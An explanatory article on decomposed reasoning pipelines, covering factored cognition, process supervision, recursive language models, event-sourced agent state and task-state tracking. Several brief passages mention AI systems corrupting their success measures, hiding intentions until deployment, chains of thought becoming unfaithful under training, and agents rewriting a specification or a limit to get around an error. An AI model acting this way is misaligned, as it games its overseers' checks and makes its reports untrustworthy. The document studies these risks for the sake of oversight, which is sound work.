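# Decomposed reasoning pipelines: AI problem solving in small steps with state kept outside the model

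## What is a decomposed reasoning pipeline, and why keep its state outside the model?

A decomposed reasoning pipeline solves a problem through many small, separate calls to a language model and keeps whatever passes between the calls in a form that people and programs can read. A program, or sometimes another model, connects the calls. A pipeline might review a contract clause by clause, or answer a medical question from a stack of published trials, and leave a written record of the state of the work after every step. The usual alternative is to give one model the whole problem and let it reason from start to finish. People who build pipelines hope that someone can check each step instead of taking the answer on trust.

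### Calls, context and latent state

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. In a model call, a program sends the model text, called the prompt, and gets text back. The context is all the text the model can see while it writes, including its own unfinished reply. *Context windows*, part of the AI company Anthropic's documentation for programmers, compares the context to working memory. Anthropic's current models can hold up to a million tokens in context, but accuracy and recall drop as it fills.

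By default, the model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that a program continuing a conversation with one of Anthropic's models has to send the whole history with each request, and that the programmer can write the model's earlier replies by hand. This is convenient for a pipeline because the designer decides what information about earlier work each call receives. Something outside the model must store that information and pass it on.

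Within a call, the network turns the context into activations, large arrays of numbers that pass from layer to layer. These activations are the model's latent state, and nobody can read them directly. Anthropic says that its own developers do not understand how its models do most of what they do.

A model can write out some of its reasoning before its answer, within the same context, as a chain of thought. It can then use this text in later steps. In a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model processes a token. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only as a written token, which the model then reads. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent reasoning steps has to pass through the written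 text at some point. They also called that text incomplete, since other relevant reasoning can stay in the activations.

No setting on Anthropic's models returns the raw chain of thought, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. The programmer receives either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to send back with the next request. OpenAI likewise lets some of its models reuse reasoning from earlier turns while hiding the text from the programmer. This reasoning is outside the model between requests, but the programmer cannot read it. The external state that pipeline builders need passes from step to step in readable form, as text, records, program variables or formal statements.

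### The four parts and the basic loop

A pipeline has a controller, a worker, an external state and a checker. The controller is the program or model that decides which step comes next and what input the worker gets. The worker is the model call that carries out the step. The external state holds the results so far, and the checker accepts or rejects each new result. A checker can be a few lines of code, a proof checker, another model or a person.

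Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, wrote the loop down compactly (LLM stands for large language model). Let x₀ be the problem as given and xᵢ the state after i steps, with one step to a call. The controller puts xᵢ into a template φ, which makes a prompt. The worker M replies with some text r. Two parsers, which are ordinary code, then extract the result of the step, a, and the state for the next step:

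```
rᵢ₊₁ ~ M(φ(xᵢ))
aᵢ₊₁ = ψₐ(rᵢ₊₁)
xᵢ₊₁ = ψₓ(rᵢ₊₁)
```

The sign ~ means that the reply is sampled at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The pipeline discards anything the parsers do not extract, including any reasoning the worker wrote before the result, and the next worker starts from xᵢ₊₁ alone. The checker, which these three lines omit, runs between the reply and the update. If it rejects a reply, the controller can ask again or stop.

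If a task has s steps and each call does m of them, the pipeline makes s/m calls. At m = s one call does everything, and at m = 1 every step gets its own call. Meyerson and colleagues favour m = 1 for long tasks. They argue that a model doing everything in one call becomes less reliable as its earlier output accumulates, while a model given one step gets only the information that step needs. They acknowledge that s calls give s chances to fail, so their approach depends on correcting errors at every step.

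Keeping state outside the model also lets an interrupted run resume from its last saved point. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of systems built around language models, lists this as one benefit of external memory, along with letting oversight tools inspect and constrain what the memory holds.

### An invoice check, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether three invoices, for 120 EUR, 45 EUR and 80 USD, together exceed a limit of 250 USD. The exchange rate is 1.10 USD per EUR. A pipeline could divide the work like this:

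| Step | Work given to the worker | Record after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 120 EUR, 45 EUR, 80 USD; 1.10 USD per EUR; limit 250 USD |
| 1 | Add the euro invoices | Euro invoices: 165 EUR |
| 2 | Convert the sum to dollars | Euro invoices in dollars: 181.50 USD |
| 3 | Add the dollar invoice | Total: 261.50 USD |
| 4 | Compare the total with the limit | Over the limit |

The worker at step 2 receives the figure of 165 EUR and the rate, and has no need of the invoices themselves. A checker at that point multiplies 165 by 1.10 and compares. (No sensible designer would pay a language model for sums that a calculator does for nothing. The steps stand in for harder ones, such as deciding which figure on a scanned page is the amount due.)

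When a model does the same task in a single opaque call, the caller sees only the reply "over the limit", which is correct. If the model had forgotten to convert the euros, it would have added 120, 45 and 80, got 245, and declared the invoices within the limit. Or it might have applied the exchange rate to every amount, including the dollars, and got 269.50. The verdict would then be correct despite the wrong sum, so even a caller who knew the correct verdict would not notice the error. In the pipeline, either error would leave a wrong figure in the record for a checker to catch.

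Replies this bare are common. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the model answers a multiple-choice question with the letter C. The thinking field is empty, but the usage count is 32 output tokens because hidden reasoning counts as output.

A chain of thought falls in between. A model could write the same four results in one reply, and they would look much like the pipeline's record. But no checker would test each result before the model wrote the next. The model would also still have all three invoices in its context when it wrote its verdict, so it could have reached that verdict through reasoning other than the steps it wrote down.

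### Factored cognition

The idea predates the models that now carry it out. Ought, a non-profit research group, presented it in talks in spring 2018 as *factored cognition*, the breaking of sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes. Each copy then gets 100 copies of its own, and so on. The point is to consider which questions would still be out of reach. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sat on Ought's board, calls the repeated step *amplification*.

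Ought's 2018 pipeline used people as the workers. Each person had a workspace with one question and could answer it, make notes on a scratchpad or pose sub-questions, which went to other people in their own workspaces. Only the questions and the answers to sub-questions passed between workspaces. A person's thinking is about as hard to inspect as a neural network's, so each person worked for only a short time. Ought argued that this limit would prevent unobserved latent state from building up. It wanted to record the work as training data so that machines could later imitate the people.

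Ought also described a kind of problem that the method might not be able to solve. A student who solves an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook draws on concepts and habits from all the easier exercises before it. Ought was not sure how strangers with 15 minutes each could replace that slow, implicit learning with explicit notes.

By 2023, language models had replaced the workers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) is a paper from Ought about pipelines that answer questions about scientific papers. It states that models can reason "end-to-end, with hidden latent state, or compositionally, with transparent intermediate state".

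### Process and outcome supervision

Ought's interest in readable steps came from a worry about how developers train AI systems. Developers can judge or train a system only on its final result, which is called outcome supervision, or on its steps, which is called process supervision. Ought (2022) illustrated process supervision with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they had not seen very similar telescopes succeed.

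Its contrasting case was MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess at expert level. Part of MuZero looks like a model of the game world, but training adjusted all the parts together to maximise reward, so that part need not represent anything a person would recognise. Similarly, if developers tune all of a pipeline's steps together against one final score, the steps may no longer match their labels.

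Ought feared outcome supervision for two reasons. First, for long-range forecasts and many policy decisions, outcomes are expensive to collect or arrive decades late, which leaves little to train on. Second, any measure of success only approximates what people want and can't fully separate what is good from what seems good. A capable enough system will corrupt the measurement whenever that is the easier way to a high score. Reppert and colleagues added the extreme case of a model that behaves well in training and hides its intentions until it is deployed. Even so, they expected outcome-based training to perform better unless the tools for process supervision improved.

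The invoice check is a small example of the problem. A judge who sees only the verdict gives full marks to the model that mistakenly multiplied dollars by the exchange rate.

Ought's case was about future systems and had little experimental support in 2022. Korbak and colleagues warn that process supervision has its own risk, because training a chain of thought to look right may make it a worse guide to how the model decides. A pipeline also still relies on outcome training. Ought conceded that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training sets every internal number to whatever makes the whole network perform well. Each worker in the pipeline is still a black box, though it is smaller and has a narrower job.

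### Three aims that people run together

A designer may want a pipeline to get more answers right, to make mistakes easier to find, or to show people why the model answered as it did. Achieving one of these goals does not guarantee the others.

An early experiment by EleutherAI, an AI research group, showed that written intermediate results can raise a model's accuracy whether or not anybody reads them. The group gave nested sums such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9 to GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. When the examples in the prompt spelled out every intermediate step, GPT-3 did the same and got 66% of the simplest problems right, against 15% when it had to answer at once. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 17% and 1.6%. Padding the prompt with blanks, which allowed as much computation as the written steps, brought no improvement. Those tests used single replies. In a second task, separate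 calls split a function into parts and then combined the values, which gave 22% accuracy on the simplest problems, against 2.8% for direct answers. GPT-3 is long out of date, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to present models.

A person or program has to read the steps to find mistakes, but neither needs to understand how the model works. Someone who multiplies 165 by 1.10 can reject a wrong conversion without knowing how the worker produced it. EleutherAI could see from the written steps that GPT-3 often made a mistake in one line and carried it through to the answer, which a final score would not have shown.

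It is harder to know why a model gave its answer, because the record has to be what produced the answer and not just a plausible account of it. Reppert and colleagues noted that nobody can verify that the reasoning written in a chain of thought was necessary for the answer. They saw an advantage in separate calls. If one call writes the reasoning and a second receives it, with no other information from which it could solve the task directly, then the reasoning was part of the causal chain. The worker at step 4 of the invoice check has seen only 261.50 and 250, so unless it guessed, its verdict rests on those figures. This argument does not cover what happens within a call, however. The worker at step 2 arrived at 181.50 through its activations, and if it adds an explanation, researchers would have to test whether that explanation is faithful.

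## How is a problem split into steps, and who decides the split?

In the invoice check, someone decided before the run that the pipeline would add the euro invoices first and then convert the sum. That choice was easy, but on harder problems the split can determine whether the pipeline works at all. Builders have handled it in three ways. A person can write the split as a program, a model can write it while working on the problem, or the designer can cut the task in advance into the smallest units that a known procedure allows.

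### A split that a person writes

*Large Language Model Programs* (2023), by Schlag and colleagues, described pipelines whose controller is an ordinary program. Finding a good program takes trial and error. Reppert and colleagues wrote down how they did it for Elicit, Ought's research assistant, which answers questions about published papers. They call the method iterated decomposition, and it has five stages:

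1. Write the simplest split that a model could carry out, such as finding the relevant passage and then answering from it.
2. Run it on papers for which people have already written correct answers.
3. Score the results, by hand or with a model.
4. Read the intermediate inputs and outputs of the failures to find the step that went wrong.
5. Improve that step by splitting it further, changing its prompt or giving it better text, then return to stage 2.

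Stage 4 is tedious when one answer takes hundreds or thousands of model calls. Ought built a viewer for this stage, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), which records the inputs and outputs of functions in a Python program. A developer can browse the calls as a tree, from the overall question down to single prompts, or pick one function and compare all its calls in a table. Clicking on a call shows its full prompt, with colours marking the text the program filled in.

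One of Ought's test tasks was to find out whether a medical trial used a placebo (an imitation treatment without the active ingredient) and, if so, what it was. Elicit's existing method ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and had text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model, answer from the top one. This method got the yes-or-no question wrong for 14 of 48 trials. All 14 had used a placebo. The errors came mainly from the choice of paragraph. In ten of the trials the chosen paragraph held no sign of a placebo, and in the other four it mentioned one without describing it fully.

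The developers then wrote a longer program, modelled on how they read such papers themselves. It takes two routes to the yes-or-no question, one through the trial's arms (the groups that get different treatments) and one through every paragraph in turn. On a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin, a simplified run looks like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare paragraphs in pairs to find the most relevant, then name the arms | Azithromycin; placebo |
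| Describe each arm | The antibiotic; the same liquid without it, in an identical bottle |
| Does either arm look like a placebo? | Yes |
| Could participants tell which arm they were in? | Yes |
| Verdict from the arms | Unclear |
| Does this paragraph show that the trial used a placebo? (asked of each one) | Yes, unclear, … |
| Verdict from the paragraphs | Yes |
| Combined verdict | Yes |

The answer about participants looks wrong, since the bottles were identical. ICE showed the same pattern in other papers. Whenever the route through the trial arms found a placebo, it also found that participants might be able to tell which treatment they were getting, so its final answer was "unclear". Nearly all the improvement came from running the question on every paragraph. The route through the arms seemed sensible but added almost nothing, which the developers could not have learned from the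 final score.

To describe the placebo, the program ranks paragraphs by the same pairwise comparison and answers from several of them, because the details are often scattered. Reppert and colleagues compared five methods on trials they had held back for testing:

| Method | Placebo or not (48 trials) | Description (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit's existing method | 71% | 25% |
| Elicit's method with another way of choosing the text | 65% | 10% |
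| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Final program | 98% | 65% |
| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |

The keyword rule uses no language model. It answers "no" if the paper contains a phrase such as "open-label", otherwise "yes" if it contains "placebo", and it gives the first matching sentence as the description. On the yes-or-no question it came within two trials of the final program, so most of that gain was possible without a model or an elaborate split. The rule was useless for descriptions. The split did help there, raising the number of correct answers from 5 (25%) to 13 (65%), though out of only 20.

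A second task was to report how well participants stuck to their treatment. The existing method scored 53% on 135 answers. In 51 of its 64 errors, it reported that the paper contained no information on this when it did, and in each of those 51 cases the ranking had picked the wrong paragraph. The developers replaced the ranking with a measure of the probability that text-davinci-002 assigned, for each paragraph, to the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". They kept the paragraphs where that probability was low. This raised the score to 61%, and adding a few worked examples to the answering prompt raised it to 70%. On the placebo task, selecting text the same way had not improved on Elicit's existing method. Some extra steps lowered the score. When a further call cut the selected paragraphs down to the ones it judged necessary, the score fell from 61% to 54%.

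The split also worked outside medicine. With new examples, the same program raised accuracy from 38% to 69% on 100 questions from QASPER, a collection of questions that natural language processing researchers asked about papers in their field.

The split that Reppert and colleagues arrived at may be less useful with newer models. The prompt and reply of text-davinci-002 together could hold only 4,096 tokens, and they credit most of their gains to helping the model use long texts. A model that can take in the whole paper needs less of that help. The debugging method should stay useful for longer, but the developers always had correct answers to compare with, which is a demanding requirement. Without those answers, they would have had to judge each step by its own logic.

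### A split that a model writes

When a hand-written program splits the problem, a person has to write and debug a new program for each kind of question. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) have the model split the problem instead, using three prompts. The splitting prompt tells the model that it manages a few workers and asks it either to list sub-problems or to reply "This is a unit problem". Each sub-problem goes through the same prompt, and the splitting continues until only unit problems remain. A solving prompt then handles the unit problems, and a merging prompt combines their solutions level by level.

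The workers never see the original problem, so each sub-problem has to contain everything needed to solve it. If one sub-problem depends on another, the model refers to it by a label in braces, and a scheduler (ordinary code) solves the earlier one first and pastes in the result. Take the task of replacing each word in the list [Lucy, Abdou, Olivier] by its length plus one, reversing the list and returning the first two items:

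```
ROOT   the whole task                              → [8, 6]
  P-1    replace each word by its length plus one  → [5, 6, 8]
    P-1.1  length of "Lucy"                        → 4
    P-1.2  length of "Abdou"                       → 5
    P-1.3  length of "Olivier"                     → 7
    P-1.4  add one to {P-1.1}, {P-1.2}, {P-1.3}    → [5, 6, 8]
  P-2    reverse the list {P-1}                    → [8, 6, 5]
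```

The paper's appendix includes a full run of this example in which one step gives the length of "Olivier" as 6 instead of 7. Every later step is correct for the input it received, and the final answer is [7, 6]. A reader can find the miscount in the record in seconds.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also worked out when splitting can pay. Let d be the probability that the model splits problem X correctly, m the probability that it merges correctly, and u(X) the probability that it solves X in one go. If X has w parts, the probability of a correct answer by splitting is

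```
s(X) = d · m · p(X₁) · p(X₂) · … · p(X_w)
```

where p is u for a unit and s for a part that the model splits again. No factor can exceed 1. Splitting therefore beats a direct attempt only if d · m is greater than u(X), which means that splitting and merging together must be easier than solving. Each part must also be easier than the whole. The formula treats every mistake as fatal, whereas the merging prompt invites the model to repair mistakes it notices. A merge that discards bad sub-solutions and starts again is really a direct attempt at the whole problem.

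The experiments used Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and compared splitting with sampling several chains of thought and keeping the most consistent answer. In one task, the model had to pick out the letter at a given position in each word of a list and join the letters. When the prompts contained only examples of unrelated tasks, splitting began to outperform chain of thought at between 10 and 20 words. In another task, the model had to replace each word with its length and reverse the list, and splitting began to outperform at between 5 and 7 words. Splitting did not help with shorter lists.

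Even where splitting gave better results, the final answers could be poor. On lists of 90 words, the model split correctly every time, merged correctly 81% of the time and solved 90% of the units, but only 11% of the final answers were right. Cutting a list into shorter lists leaves little room for error, which makes the perfect splitting score less impressive and the tests weak evidence about problems whose parts are not obvious. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues say that many problems in the natural sciences do not divide easily.

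A model can also split a problem by writing code. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) gave the model a REPL, an interactive programming session that runs each piece of code as it arrives and keeps the variables between runs. The model could open a new session for a sub-task. This session received arguments and returned an answer, but shared no variables with its parent.

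Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, put the input itself into the session. A recursive language model, or RLM, stores the user's text as a variable and shows the model only a description of it, such as its length and its opening. The model then writes code to look at the text, cut it up and call itself on the pieces:

```
session ← new session with the user's text stored as a variable
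session ← session + a function that calls the model on any text
history ← [length and opening of the text]
repeat:
    code            ← model(history)
    session, output ← run(session, code)
    history         ← history + code + [short extract of output]
    if the code has set the variable Final: return Final
```

Only extracts go into the history, so the input does not fill up the model's context. Code in the session can call the model, so a short program can launch a call for every line of a long document, or for every pair of lines. An ordinary agent that writes out each request in words can delegate only a handful of tasks.

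Zhang and colleagues tested two models as RLMs: OpenAI's GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini taking the sub-calls, and the open model Qwen3-Coder. On the test called OOLONG, a model has to label nearly every entry in a long list and add up the labels. A harder version asks about pairs of entries. At recursion depth 1 the sub-calls are plain model calls, and at greater depths they can open sessions and make sub-calls of their own. The scores, out of 100, were:

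| | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct call | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code without sub-calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 improved with every extra level of recursion. Qwen3-Coder did not, because it often wrote code with syntax errors, and deeper recursion gave it more chances to make them. Its prompt also had to include a warning to limit its calls, because without one it made thousands of calls for basic tasks.

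A further experiment separates a model's ability to solve steps from its ability to choose them. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of problems built from interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% directly and 50.6% as an RLM. However, running it as an RLM lowered its score from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When Zhang and colleagues added hints to the prompt on how to decompose the tasks, the RLM's scores rose to 32.0% in mathematics, 46.0% in computer science and 65.6% overall. The model was the same throughout, so much of the loss must have come from how it chose to split the work.

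*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) reported weaker results for RLMs. It tested two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, with 20 samples per condition and a single run of each. Both models always found a phrase in a long text when they read it directly. As RLMs of depth 1 they scored 85% and 90%, and at depth 2 DeepSeek dropped to 70%. DeepSeek once ignored the text when asked for the "magic numbers" in it, and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% when reading directly, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. DeepSeek rose from 0% to 42.1% at depth 1, but the zero came from answers in the wrong format, so the gain is weak evidence that recursion helped. The samples are small, but the results fit the Qwen3-Coder results better than the GPT-5 ones, and they suggest that recursion suits models that handle the session well and tasks they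 can't already do.

Apart from helping with long inputs, splitting may help a model stay accurate on problems that take more steps than those it was trained on. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on identical worked solutions. One was given the whole trace so far. The other, following a design from *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), was given only the current sub-problem and passed back only its answer. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1) with arithmetic modulo 10, for example, the second kind opens a context for square(double(2)), gets back 6, and adds 1. On problems like those in training, the full-trace model caught up once it had enough data, but on traces only modestly longer its accuracy collapsed while the other model stayed accurate. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the full-trace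 model learning to copy nearby values that happened to equal the answer in training, a shortcut that isn't available when those values are kept out of the context.

### A split fixed in advance

An RLM has no set limit on how many calls it makes or when it stops. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, kept the stored input but took most of the decisions away from the model. Their system, λ-RLM, shows the model the first 500 characters of the input and asks it to pick a task type from a menu, such as search, classify or summarise. A planner made of ordinary code looks up the plan for that type and chooses two numbers: k, the number of pieces in each cut, and τ, the length at which cutting stops. For an input P the rest follows:

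```
solve(P) = model(P)                              if P is no longer than τ
solve(P) = combine(solve(P₁), …, solve(P_k))     otherwise
```

Each piece is shorter than the one it was cut from, so the splitting must end. If each cut makes k pieces, an input of length n takes k^d + 1 model calls, where d is the number of levels of splitting, equal to log_k(n/τ) rounded up. The extra call picks the task type. The total can be calculated before the run. For example, an input ten times as long as τ needs four levels and 17 calls if each cut makes two pieces.

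Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM with RLMs on nine open models and four tasks. λ-RLM was more accurate in 29 of 36 comparisons, including all 12 with weak models but only 6 of 12 with strong ones. Strong models did better with free-form code on questions about software repositories, where they could split files by function or go back and reread. A fixed split appears to compensate for poor planning but limit models that plan well. The scores for models reading the input directly look oddly low, since none of the nine scored above 35.2% on the phrase-finding test, where both of Wang's models scored 100%. The comparison between λ-RLM and RLMs is therefore more useful.

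λ-RLM stops cutting when a piece is short. But length is a poor guide to how much reasoning a piece takes, since one paragraph can pose a harder question than a long list of names. Meyerson and colleagues, with their rule of one step to a call, cut by reasoning instead. For that purpose a unit is small enough when a worker almost always gets it right from a short prompt that contains everything it needs. The reply must also have a fixed form that the parsers can read.

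A designer can arrange this only with a known procedure for the whole task. The million-step task of Meyerson and colleagues was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Under a textbook rule that solves it, the worker moves the smallest disk one peg along on every other move, always in the same direction. On the moves between, the worker makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A worker who knows the positions of the disks and the previous move can apply this rule without knowing the overall plan. One prompt template works for every step, and the number of steps is known from the start.

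Without such a rule, the designer would not know what to ask for at each step or which facts to carry forward. Choosing the next move would require reasoning about the whole puzzle, so the step would no longer be small. Ought's developers had no such rule for the placebo task. They made a reasonable guess at the steps, but half of it turned out not to matter.

An ordinary program could follow a complete rule without a model. A fixed split is more useful when the order of work is known but the units require an understanding of language. For example, on the paired version of OOLONG, the model in λ-RLM labels the entries, and code then forms the pairs without further model calls, however many pairs there are.

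### What an inspector can see

| Pipeline | What an inspector can read before the run | What the run adds to the record | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program by a person (Reppert and colleagues) | The program and all its prompts | The input and output of every call | The result of each step and, occasionally, which step comes next |
| Split in words by a model (Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues) | Three general prompts | A tree of sub-problems with their solutions | Where to cut, when to stop cutting, how to merge, and the solutions |
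| Split in code by a model (Zhang and colleagues) | One general prompt | Code, variables and the replies to sub-calls | All of that, plus how much of the input to read and when to finish |
| Fixed plan (Roy and colleagues) | The plan for each task type and the number of calls | The answers on the short pieces | The task type and those answers |
| Smallest units (Meyerson and colleagues) | The rule, the template and the parsers | The state after every step | One small result per call |

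These differences affect how much work an inspection takes. A fixed program's split can be reviewed once, because every later run uses the same one. When the model writes the split, each run is a new program that nobody has read. The RLM is the hardest to inspect. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes the RLM's accumulated state as an unstructured buffer and its stopping rule as implicit, so an inspector has to work out what the variables mean and whether the model stopped too soon.

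The code does at least leave evidence of shortcuts. When Zhang and colleagues removed Qwen3-Coder's sub-calls, it used keyword searches to label the entries in OOLONG, and anyone reading the code could see that no model had read them. If the split is fixed instead, a badly chosen step, such as asking whether participants could tell which trial arm they were in, fails in the same way on paper after paper, and no worker can change it.

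## What is written down between steps, and who may change it?

However the work is split, each worker depends on the record that earlier steps left. The designer has to choose its form and who may change it. The invoice check needed only a line or two of text per step. Larger pipelines use free text, structured records, program variables and files, or append-only logs, often several at once.

| Form | What it can hold | What a program can check | What tends to get lost |
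|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, such as notes or a summary | Anything a model can put into words, including doubts and reasons | Length, and whether particular names or numbers appear | Rules and details that the writer left out |
| Structured records | Facts that fit fields chosen in advance | Types, ranges, required fields, permitted changes of status | Whatever has no field |
| Variables and files | Whole documents, data and code | Whether code passes its tests, whether a file has changed | Earlier versions, and instructions that nobody saved |
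| Append-only log | Every recorded change, in order | Whether the current state follows from the log | Anything that happened without an entry |

Some pipelines pass formal statements from one step to the next, which a proof checker can test. Others pass vectors of activations, which are latent rather than external state.

*AgentR* (Samanta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a literature review pipeline built around structured records. One model call turns a research abstract into six fields, such as the problem, the methods and the constraints. A second turns those fields into search queries, and further calls score candidate papers. The program stores a reply only if it fits a schema, which is a list of required fields with their types and ranges. For example, the score for how closely a paper competes with the user's own work must be a number from 0 to 10. If a reply doesn't fit the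 schema, the program retries. The database also holds the status of each project and paper, so if the second stage fails, the pipeline doesn't have to repeat the first.

In a development version with 14 projects and 44 papers, 129 of 130 jobs finished, and the one that failed was an email notification. This was light use, and the code for rebuilding lost jobs from the database was incomplete. The schema also cannot be used to check whether a paper deserved its score. Samanta and colleagues estimated how stable the scores were by simulating random variation, not by having a model score the same papers again.

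Variables and files can hold far more than a model's context. Recursive language models keep the whole input in a variable, and a coding agent (a model that works in a loop and uses tools) keeps its program on disk. Both can reread the original, which a worker with only a summary cannot do. But overwriting an old version erases the record of what changed.

### Restarting from a short text

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, tested how little text a model needs in order to carry on reasoning. Their method, Delethink, cuts one long chain of thought into chunks. The model first writes up to 8,000 tokens. A program then clears the context and starts a new one that contains the question and only the last 4,000 tokens of the reasoning, and the model writes up to 4,000 more. If q is the question and yₗ₋₁ is what the model wrote in the previous chunk, the prompt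 for chunk l is

```
xₗ = q + (last m tokens of yₗ₋₁)
```

Five chunks with m = 4,000 allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning, although the model never processes more than 8,000 of them at once. The program also keeps the first hundred tokens of the first chunk, in case they contain a plan. "Markovian" means that what happens next depends only on the present state.

At each restart the program also discards the stored activations, and the model processes the carried text afresh. Everything carried over is therefore readable. This text is whatever the model wrote last rather than a summary, and nothing checks it.

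Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in this way and rewarded it only for correct final answers, so it had to put whatever it would need later near the end of each chunk. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, it matched or beat the same model trained with all 24,000 tokens in its context. It also kept improving when allowed up to 128,000 tokens, while the conventionally trained model levelled off. Training on chains averaging 96,000 tokens would take an estimated 7 months on one Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 27 for the conventional method, because the computation needed to attend to a context grows with the square of its length.

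How much text has to carry over depends on the model and the task. With 8,000-token chunks, cutting the carried text from 7,000 tokens to 1,000 hardly affected one family of models but lowered the accuracy of another, Qwen3, on mathematics and coding. Crosswords were harder for the method because a solver needs every word filled in so far, whereas a proof can often continue from its latest result. Two larger models, without special training, did about as well as usual on 7 × 7 grids but worse on 14 × 14 grids.

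Delethink is a weak form of external state for inspecting the work. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not encourage the model to keep the carried text clear to other readers.

### Event sourcing

A Delethink model writes its own state without restriction. Event sourcing, an established technique in software engineering, takes that freedom away. A program stores every change in order and calculates the current state from the changes, much as a bank calculates a balance from transactions. Dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, applied it to models that write software. ESAA stands for Event Sourcing for Autonomous Agents, and it works like this:

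1. The controller gives the model a task and the part of the current state that the task needs.
2. The model proposes a change as a record with named fields. It has no permission to write to the project's files or to the log.
3. A fixed program compares the proposal with a contract, which lists the required fields, the actions allowed for this kind of task and the folders the model may propose to change. If the proposal breaks the contract, the program logs a rejection and leaves the project alone.
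4. If the proposal passes, the program adds it to the log and changes the files.
5. The program rebuilds the current state, a list of tasks with their status, by replaying the log from the first event.
6. It computes a hash of the rebuilt state, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and compares it with the stored one. A mismatch means that the stored state no longer follows from the log.

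A finished task can never go back to being unfinished. If someone finds a defect, the correction enters the log as a new task.

Applied to the invoice check, part of the log might look like this:

```
1  start      120 EUR, 45 EUR, 80 USD; 1.10 USD per EUR; limit 250 USD
2  accepted   worker 1 proposes: euro invoices = 165 EUR
3  rejected   worker 2 proposes: limit = 300 USD
4  accepted   worker 2 proposes: euro invoices in dollars = 181.50 USD
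```

The contract for step 2 covers only the converted sum, so the program rejects the new limit. If worker 2 had been able to edit the record directly, it would have replaced the limit of 250 with 300. The last step would then have found the total of 261.50 within the limit, and nobody reading the final record could have seen that the limit had changed. Dos Santos Filho had such failures in mind, including agents that rewrite a specification to get around an error.

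Direct editing can also go wrong when every worker behaves sensibly. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents that share a $100,000 budget. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each sees only its own part of the state, so both may spend at once and exceed the budget. Sterling's design sends all proposals to a single decision-maker, a fixed checklist of rules that applies to the whole state. It logs every refusal with the rule the change would have broken.

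The evidence for ESAA comes from two projects, a small web page and a clinical dashboard on which four models worked at the same time. Neither was compared with direct editing. The program rejected no proposals in either, so the models evidently could keep to the contract, but the projects provide little evidence of how well ESAA stops bad changes. The dashboard was unfinished. Dos Santos Filho reports 31 of 50 tasks completed but only 30 completion events in the log, the sort of mismatch that replay ought to expose.

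### Reminding a model or stopping it

An accurate record doesn't help if the model ignores it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how often this happens. They gave models the plan for a purchasing project, followed by a scripted 44-turn conversation. The simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. The model was supposed to do each step once, repeat a step only when explicitly ordered to, and refuse any step whose prerequisites were missing.

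A program outside the model tracked the project as a state machine, in which each step was marked to do, blocked, done or cancelled. The model under test first extracted the steps and their dependencies from the plan. After that, the program marked a step done only when it found a receipt, a line with the step's code and the current work order number. Writing "step 3 is complete" without a receipt did not change the step's status. On each turn, a separate model call, the matcher, identified which step the user meant.

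Zhang, Kweon and Han then varied how this state affected the model. Each figure below comes from 128 conversations with ten-step plans. A conversation counted as a success only if the model made no mistake in any turn.

| What the model got | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each turn | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
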